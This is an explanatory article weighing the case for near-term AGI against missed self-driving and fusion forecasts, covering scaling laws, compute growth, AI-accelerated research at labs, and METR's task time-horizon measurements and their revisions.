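# Why AGI proponents say language-model scaling trends differ from self-driving and fusion hype

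## Missed forecasts for self-driving cars and fusion, and the reply about language models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most human intellectual work, though some writers define it more strictly, requiring that it also be able to drive a car, for example, and others less strictly. Several heads of the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have forecast AGI within a few years. Skeptics usually point to self-driving cars and fusion power, which technologists also said were imminent but which did not arrive by the promised dates. Proponents reply that the comparison fails because progress in language models follows trends that anyone can measure and project forward.

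### Self-driving cars

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, has the longest record of missed dates. In December 2015 he expected "complete autonomy" in about two years. In October 2016 he set a goal for a Tesla to drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He missed all three dates, and in each year from 2020 to 2023 he forecast full self-driving by the end of that year. Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front passenger seat. It began running some cars without the monitor in January 2026, eight years after the first deadline.

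In a May 2019 blog post, *AGI Has Been Delayed*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks responded to the million-robotaxi forecast by correctly predicting that there would be none by December 31, 2020. To count, a robotaxi had to drive on ordinary streets in ordinary traffic without a human safety driver, carrying members of the public who chose the destination and paid for the ride.

Other industry leaders besides Musk were also too optimistic. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project until around the time it became Waymo, once hoped that driverless cars would be so plentiful by 2020 that his son would never need a driver's license. By 2019, according to Brooks, he was talking about a slow integration over "30 to 50 years". Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, said in 2016 that Ford would have a car with no steering wheel in commercial ride service by 2021. Ford and Volkswagen instead shut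 down Argo AI, their joint self-driving venture, in 2022.

These people had all seen cars drive themselves, which may have misled them. Brooks was in the audience in 1987 when the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns announced that his vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on an autobahn near Munich. Such a demonstration shows how a system performs on an average stretch of road, but a driverless taxi service also has to handle rare cases, such as odd roadworks or a pedestrian behaving strangely. Brooks blamed those cases for the delay.

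Robotaxis are now an ordinary business in some places, but not yet a profitable one. Waymo operates in 15 US cities (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*), and the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Tesla runs cars without a supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida. Waymo reports that its cars drove 270 million miles without a driver in five of its main markets through June 2026, with 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had.

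### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by forcing light atomic nuclei together. In 1955, while presiding over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that researchers would learn to release that energy in a controlled way within two decades. No machine was close to doing this in 1975.

The US government's 1976 fusion plan, from the Energy Research and Development Administration, laid out five levels of funding and estimated when four of them would produce a demonstration power plant. The date was 1990 with maximum effort, and 1993, 1998 or 2005 with slower programs. The plan gave no date for the lowest level, which roughly meant carrying on as before. US fusion budgets rose for a few years and then fell, eventually below even that lowest path. The plan's estimates were therefore never tested, and nobody knows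 whether the higher funding would have produced a plant.

Later target dates for fusion slipped even though the projects had funding. The governments behind ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and expected to switch the machine on in 2016. In 2024, the project moved the start of research operations to 2034. In 2021, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an MIT spinoff, aimed to complete its demonstration machine, SPARC, in 2025. In August 2026, its chief executive described SPARC as "about 80% complete" (Trabish, 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*).

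As of that month, only one machine, the National Ignition Facility in California, had produced more energy from fusion than it took to sustain the reaction. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, an article on Commonwealth Fusion's own site, acknowledges this and promises that SPARC will start up "in coming months". The National Ignition Facility's result counts only the laser energy that reached the fuel, not the much larger amount of electricity that the lasers used. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid.

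Fusion companies keep announcing new dates. Commonwealth Fusion has applied to connect a plant to the grid in the 2030s. August (2026) introduces this news in *Less Than 10 Years?* with the old joke that fusion is always ten years away. Helion Energy still plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, a promise that TechSpot openly doubts in *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

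### The inference from past failures

The skeptics' argument runs roughly like this:

1. The people who know a promising field best, and who often have money riding on it, say that a breakthrough is a few years away.
2. In self-driving cars and in fusion, such people said so again and again, and reality kept coming in later than they forecast.
3. AGI looks like the same sort of case from the outside. It has confident insiders, large investments and striking demonstrations.
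4. So an outsider should discount the insiders' dates for AGI, by moving them later or by trusting them less.

This argument is appealing because it requires no knowledge of neural networks. It relies only on how forecasts for similar technologies have turned out, including earlier forecasts for AI itself. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

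A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030*, a 2025 essay by Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the comparison bluntly. The commenter listed Musk's yearly promises and suspected technology executives of revising their forecasts so that the breakthrough is "always the same amount of time away from the present moment". The most relevant example was Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who in 2023 predicted something like AGI in two to three years and was still saying two to three years about twenty months later. Todd replied that the earlier forecast was about a model that could hold an hour's conversation like a well-educated person, while the later one was about AI that could do serious scientific work. That distinction is fair, but Todd also granted that Amodei had probably been too optimistic.

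Missed forecasts for self-driving cars and fusion don't establish how much to discount AGI forecasts, because the answer depends heavily on which examples are chosen. Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress, particularly in AI. One of Brooks's readers recalled experts saying in 2014 that a program able to beat the best humans at Go was at least ten years off. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in 2016. Todd made a similar point after a commenter on his essay cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave even odds of automating all human jobs only by 2116. He replied that the experts surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to need until 2025 to write simple Python programs, which it could probably do already. Errors in both directions support wide uncertainty about AGI rather than a uniform delay.

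Brooks argues that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to drive a car, so driving is "a lower bound" on AGI. If full self-driving is 30 to 50 years away, AGI must be at least as far off. This argument does not depend on anyone's track record. Brooks thought AGI was much further away than that. When the writer Martin Ford asked 18 AI researchers for a date, their average answer was around 2099, while Brooks said 2200 and later wished he had said 2300.

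The argument is valid, but both premises are weaker than they look. The figure of 30 to 50 years came from an insider whose previous forecast had been wrong. Waymo's service in 15 cities does not refute it, because Brooks took Urmson to mean cars that can drive anywhere without changes to the roads, and nobody sells such a car. But a reader of the post found interviews from the same period in which Urmson expected small-scale deployments within five years, and those did arrive. The other premise depends on what AGI means. A model that could do the work of a mathematician, a lawyer and a programmer but could not merge onto a highway would fail Brooks's test but still do a great deal of human intellectual work.

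Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, took a position in between. He wrote in *The AI Progress Paradox* that the time to AGI appeared to be measured in "decades", but admitted that this felt foolhardy when people keep announcing that AI is nowhere near doing something just before it does it. To reconcile fast progress with a distant AGI, he separated the problems that AI has been solving from a harder group, in which he put self-driving cars.

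### The reply: measured trends

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to measurements of a quantity over time and extending it past the last measurement. Exponential growth is easiest to summarize by its doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. Something that quadruples every year has a doubling time of six months and grows 64-fold in three years.

Robotaxis illustrate why real past growth doesn't establish that growth will continue. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to company figures given in Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. That tenfold rise in 22 months implies a doubling time of a little under seven months. At that rate, Waymo would reach about a million rides a week by October 2026. In October, the company's public figure was still "more than 500,000".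 That is a minimum, so the true number may be much higher, but it doesn't show that rides doubled again.

Proponents of near-term AGI say that their forecasts extrapolate measured trends and that Musk's did not. Musk had a product, some impressive drives and confidence about the next year. Bhabha had even less evidence. For language models, scaling laws relate a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute (the total arithmetic used to train it). There are also measurements of the growth in training compute and of the length of tasks that AI can complete, which the research group METR tracks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a widely read 2024 essay on such trends.

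Todd replies the same way when pressed about executives' incentives. He says he is critical of using company heads' forecasts and that his argument "doesn't rest on this". He bases it on the drivers of progress, such as training compute, which has been growing about fourfold a year, and on how performance has risen with them. He considers AGI by 2030 plausible because "we may only need to sustain current trends for a few more years".

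This is a real difference, and its greatest strength is that other people can check a curve before the deadline. Anyone who doubts a doubling time can check whether the next data point falls on the line, while someone who doubted Musk in 2016 could do little except wait for 2017 to end.

Forecasting from a scaling trend still takes judgment, because someone has to choose which quantity to plot and what point on the curve would count as AGI. Todd notes that the scaling laws are not technically laws but "regularities in the data", and he puts the chance of AI with transformative effects by around 2030 at roughly even, though his estimate moves between 30% and 80% from day to day. His forecast is also conditional, much as the fusion planners' was in 1976. Spending on computing power and the number of researchers cannot keep growing at recent rates for long, so he expects that between about 2028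 and 2032 either AI will be helping to advance its own development or progress will slow. The fusion plan's dates depended on funding it never received. AI has received the money so far, which makes the comparison with fusion weaker than it first appears, but the AI forecast depends on funding in the same way.

The reply to the skeptics therefore depends on three claims, and a person can accept one without accepting the next.

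The reported growth trends are real, and the measurements reflect a general improvement in the models, not just practice at particular tests.

The language-model scaling trends will continue, although past growth does not guarantee this, as the Waymo figures suggest. For them to continue, chips, electricity, data, money and new ideas must keep coming at roughly the present pace.

Proponents argue that the scaling trends lead to AGI because a model far enough along them would be able to do most human intellectual work. When AGI arrives depends largely on how it is defined. Todd wrote in 2025 that AI able to out-reason almost all humans given an hour was "basically here already", but that AI able to do almost all remote work more cheaply than people "may well take longer" because of a long tail of bottlenecks.

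## The proponents' case from scaling laws and compute growth

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Scaling laws describe the model's loss, which is its average error on those predictions.

### Kaplan's power laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured how the loss changes as models grow. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, on web pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. The models ranged from 768 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, to 1.5 billion. The datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens.

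The loss followed a power law in each quantity, as long as the other two were plentiful. The exponent was 0.076 for parameters and 0.095 for data. For compute, spent in the best way they could find, it was 0.050:

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

This relation held across a 100-million-fold range of compute. Ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11% (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20).

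The design of the network mattered surprisingly little. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48. This supports the proponents' case because it suggested that companies could buy progress with money and chips, without waiting for a new design.

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theory of why the laws held, which made it hard to know when to trust them. Their formulas also implied that the trend had to break at around 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), give or take a factor of ten. This was because their recipe for scaling up training added data so slowly that the predicted loss would eventually fall below what so little text could support. The predicted break turned out to reflect a flaw in the recipe. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took roughly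 2×10²⁵ FLOP, and models have kept improving since.

### Chinchilla

That recipe put most extra compute into bigger models. With ten times the compute, a developer was supposed to build a model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned this advice. They trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that size and data should grow equally, so that ten times the compute buys about 3.2 times as much of each. They also fitted a formula with separate terms for the two:

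L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 estimates the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. The other two terms are the added loss from the model's limited size and from limited training data.

The earlier mistake came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues read their training runs. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to a model toward the end of training, which lowers the loss. Kaplan and colleagues kept one schedule for all their runs and used losses from partway through, before this drop had taken full effect. Training on less data therefore looked worse than it was, which distorted the trade-off between model size and data. Many of their models were also very small, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

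Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their claim by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. The penalty for size rises from 0.05 to 0.08, but the penalty for data falls further, from 0.25 to 0.16. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score by any model to be only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

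One of the fits was wrong, though. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors of the dots in a published chart and refitted the same formula. The new fit had a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and an exponent for data of 0.37 instead of 0.28. The original error ranges were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, when Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. A member of the original team traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

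The correction strengthened the main result. The faulty fit implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, which conflicted with the 20 used for Chinchilla and with the team's two other methods. The new fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives about 20. Companies now often go far beyond that ratio because a smaller model is cheaper to run once it has millions of users. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

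The basic regularity has held up well, and the claim that the trend is real is about as secure as any in the field. The history should still worry forecasters, because a close fit across eight orders of magnitude led developers to build models several times too large for about two years. Also, if the loss on some body of text has a floor of 1.69 or 1.82, no amount of compute will take it from 2.0 to 1.0. The millionfold figure holds only where Kaplan's simpler formula does.

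### Growth in compute and its limits

Scaling laws don't include dates, so to make a forecast, proponents also need estimates of how fast compute is growing and algorithms are improving. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. It also estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given loss about every eight months, a nearly threefold improvement each year. The eight-month figure is much less certain than the compute estimate, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

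Multiplying the two gives the growth of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. That growth is roughly 12- to 15-fold a year, or a little over one order of magnitude.

Whether this growth can continue depends on physical inputs. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030.

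| Input | Main constraint | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity for data centers spread over several regions | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Data | Text, plus images, video and audio | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |

Epoch AI's "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP was likely to be feasible, with power as the tightest limit. That is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, and training runs would reach it around 2029 if the trend continued. The analysis gives proponents little support for expecting growth beyond that point.

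Such a run would also cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and whether anyone pays for it depends on what investors expect to earn. So far, funding has kept up with rising costs. Epoch AI found that the cost of training leading models had been rising about 2.4-fold a year. Revenue has grown faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. The annualized rate early in 2026 was eightfold, but that is based on only a few months of data and is unlikely to last long.

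### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner used these trends to estimate a date for AGI. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler, and he attributed the improvement to three things. Compute had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, and algorithmic efficiency had grown at about the same rate. The rest came from what he called "unhobbling", which means removing limits on how people can use a model's abilities, for example by training it to follow instructions, letting it reason step by step or giving it tools.

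He then extended these trends and expected about five more orders of magnitude of effective compute by the end of 2027, with a range of three to six, and enough unhobbling to turn chatbots into agents that work like remote employees. In his view, a second jump as large as the first, starting from the level of a smart high-schooler, would produce AI that could do an AI researcher's job. He called this "strikingly plausible" and said it only required believing in straight lines on a graph.

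With a year left, his compute forecast looks about right. Companies no longer publish their training compute, but one outside guess, based on how many chips Anthropic has, puts its Claude Mythos at around 10²⁷ FLOP. That would be 50 times GPT-4's compute, an increase of 1.7 orders of magnitude in about three years, which is very close to his forecast of half an order a year. Growth has been uneven at individual companies. Epoch AI judged that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it had moved its effort to later stages of training.

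His figure for algorithmic efficiency, a gain of half an order of magnitude a year, is harder to check. Epoch's estimate is consistent with it but ranges from about a quarter to almost three quarters of an order of magnitude a year. Over four years, that range gives a total gain of between one and nearly three orders of magnitude.

Unhobbling has been the biggest success, but it is also hard to extrapolate because it has no unit and no trend line. In September 2024, a few months after the essay, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and coding agents followed. Epoch AI later examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, apparently driven by reasoning models. Aschenbrenner was right that something of this kind would matter a great deal, but he was predicting that researchers would keep having good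 ideas. That is a judgment about people, and it resembles Musk's predictions about self-driving more than Aschenbrenner admits.

### Has AI begun to do AI research?

His conclusion is the part that comes closest to AGI, and two documents from late 2026 bear on it.

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met its goal, set the previous fall, of having an automated "research intern" by that month. The term means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, three months after Aschenbrenner's deadline.

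By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and agents across the research organization were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Each researcher was also running more experiments, although they had much more compute to run them on.

But people still chose the research priorities and judged the results. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. "Intern" is a fair description of agents that need this much direction. OpenAI also met an intermediate goal on schedule, which Tesla never did with full self-driving, though OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and graded itself.

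More code and more experiments do not speed up progress proportionally. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and AI raises their code output eightfold. Under a standard economic model (Cobb–Douglas), research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8, because the other half of the job has not sped up. Experiments also need chips. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind its usage figures.

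Staff from METR, an outside group that tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to try to measure the pace of its AI progress. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and staffing. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

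The central number comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's single score combining many benchmarks. The score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer lowered the figure to 1.4. As Bot Mutiny reports, one explanation for that gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the acceleration partly an illusion. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

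METR's team also guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though they thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

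If the estimate is right, the trend that Aschenbrenner extrapolated has become steeper, for roughly the reason he gave. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is a doubling of the pace of progress plausibly due to AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, noted that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that the acceleration compounds, and it is based on a single year in which the speed-up could be anywhere between 1.1 and 2.9 times.

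Outsiders cannot settle the matter from the evidence either. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative, to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even people who saw the redacted material could interpret much of it in several ways.

Anthropic gave the public and METR different accounts of how much AI was speeding up its research. In August it said publicly that the speedup was significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a report Anthropic showed METR privately, which put the central estimate just below two and said that more than two was plausible. METR's staff calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

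This weakens the proponents' reply. The advantage of a measured trend over an executive's promise was that anyone could check it. Other researchers have refitted and corrected the Kaplan and Chinchilla curves, but they are much less able to check the speed of research inside Anthropic, which is better evidence of when AGI will arrive than the loss is.

### What a lower loss is worth

A skeptic can accept every scaling law and still ask what a model with a loss of 1.94 can do. The formulas don't give the loss at which a model could do an AI researcher's job, and Aschenbrenner's comparison of models to schoolchildren is an analogy. Kaplan and colleagues themselves wrote that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks.

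Proponents answer that lower loss has repeatedly come with better performance on tasks. Chinchilla's loss was only 1% to 3% lower than Gopher's, depending on the version of the formula used, yet it scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench, a large collection of other tasks. OpenAI went further and predicted GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

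Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. A lower loss reliably brings more ability on average, but forecasters can't use it to predict which ability comes next. Loss also explains less of models' progress than it used to, because developers now put much of their effort into training models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which Kaplan's formula does not cover. The scaling laws therefore support a forecast of better models much more strongly than a forecast of AGI in a particular year.

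### The costs behind a logarithmic axis

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the charts AI companies use make scaling look better than it is. They usually plot performance against compute or cost on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right means ten times as much. Ord points out in *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* (2025) that a steady upward line on such a chart means each equal gain takes exponentially more compute or money, as one would expect from brute force. In *The Scaling Paradox* he makes the same point about training, arguing that a method that needs a million times the resources to halve its error scales very badly.

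In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. On a logarithmic chart, the two results appear close together despite the difference in compute.

Ord's arithmetic is right, and proponents mostly don't dispute it. They answer that the inputs have been growing exponentially too. At 12- to 15-fold a year, effective compute grows a millionfold in a little over five years, so a trend that is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute is also straight when plotted against time. Prices also fall. If the cost of a given level of ability drops by 90% a year, a task that is 100 times too expensive in 2028 becomes affordable in 2030. On this view, high costs delay the use of AGI by a couple of years rather than prevent it.

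That answer holds only as long as the inputs keep growing exponentially. If growth in training compute slowed to a doubling every two years while algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the same millionfold increase would take almost ten years instead of five. It would probably take even longer, because researchers need compute to find and test better algorithms.

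## The proponents' case from the length of tasks AI can complete

A model's loss doesn't show which jobs it could do, so proponents of near-term AGI rely heavily on another trend, the length of tasks AI can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length beyond which a model is more likely to fail than succeed. This length, called the model's time horizon, has been doubling every few months for the best models.

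### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program scores the result as pass or fail. In the version METR used for most of 2026, the shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest just under 30 hours.

METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are professionals with about five years of experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that for 29%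 of the tasks, METR had no usable timing and relied on an expert's estimate.

An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for running commands and editing files, attempts each task about six to eight times. METR then fits a logistic curve, which gives the predicted chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter.

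METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes. Those figures imply a β of roughly 0.6, which means the predicted success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer. On a 24-hour task, twice the 50% horizon, it is still 40%.

METR fits this curve for each model separately, then plots the horizons against release dates. The method does not force the points into a line, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding.

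The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long a model works by itself. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when it came out. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it solved around a third every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

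METR measures a task's length by timing people who are new to the problem, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. An employee who already knew the code would often be faster. The parts of a long task must also depend on each other, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems don't count as a thousand-hour task.

Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR found similar exponential growth outside software but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to a set of mathematical problems and also treats the results as "benchmark-specific" summaries. Proponents nearly always quote the horizon for software.

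### The trend and its revisions

METR published its first results in March 2025, using 170 tasks and models going back to 2019. The horizon of the best models, meaning the length of tasks they could complete, had doubled about every seven months. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line and also better than a hyperbola, which would have meant faster-than-exponential growth.

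METR had little data on longer tasks. *How to game the METR plot* objected to drawing large conclusions about AGI "based on just 14 samples". Its example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, which solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours and none of those that take two to four hours. Because METR's curve had to fit both results, it gave a horizon of 59 minutes, even though the model solved most tasks somewhat longer than that.

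In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to the collection and removed 15, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the length of tasks that 14 models could complete and compared the doubling times, giving 95% intervals for some of them.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
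| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half. The first row also mixes old and new estimates, since METR kept the old ones for the three earliest models.

Growth since 2023 has been faster than the long-run trend on either set of tasks, but some of the speed in the last column comes from the change of tasks. The revision cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the measured growth between them faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR also disclosed that people had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, and the longest tasks matter most for measuring the newest models.

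Within months, even the tasks in this collection were too short to measure the newest models reliably. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report from The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That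 doubling time is about 110 days, equivalent to tenfold growth a year, and falls between the 131 and 89 days of the January revision. The reported trend therefore had not slowed noticeably by late 2026, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

### What a year of growth implies

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes on the revised tasks. If growth continues with a doubling time of D days, the best horizon after 365 days is:

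320 minutes × 2^(365/D)

With a doubling time of 131 days, the exponent is 2.79 and the horizon grows 6.9-fold, to about 37 hours. The last column below extends the same calculation to a month of full-time work, taken as 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours | July 2028 |
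| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours | February 2027 |

The starting point is about as uncertain as the rate. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 170 to 729 minutes. Even if the doubling time were exactly 131 days, the horizon a year later could be anywhere from 20 to 84 hours.

Faisal's figure for GPT-6 Astra, a work week of about 40 hours, is closest to the middle row. The match is rough because METR had changed the tasks in between.

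The table also helps explain why proponents don't worry much about the exact horizons. If METR's figures were all twice too high, every date in the last column would be later by one doubling time, which is three to six and a half months. An error in the doubling time matters more, and its effect grows the further ahead one looks. Depending on the doubling time used, the dates for a one-month horizon already differ by 17 months.

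### How well the measurement holds up

In March 2026, METR reported an error in its curve-fitting. A setting meant to keep the fits stable had made recent models' curves too shallow, which inflated their 50% horizons. Fixing it lowered those horizons by up to 20%. METR then tried other reasonable choices, mostly on Opus 4.6, which was closest to the limit of the tasks.

METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. Oddly, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. This happened because a few failures on easy tasks make the fitted logistic curve slope more gently, which raises the estimate. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

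Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the Opus 4.6 figure to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning tasks at which the model was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the figure.

The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest listed times are probably overestimates, since the highest values in noisy data usually are. Correcting for this might lower the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR stresses how uncertain that adjustment is.

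Even so, these corrected figures all fall within the original interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. An interval that wide is hard to contradict, but it also means the 12-hour figure alone provides little information.

The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those estimates through the whole analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the estimates could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope, which determines the doubling time.

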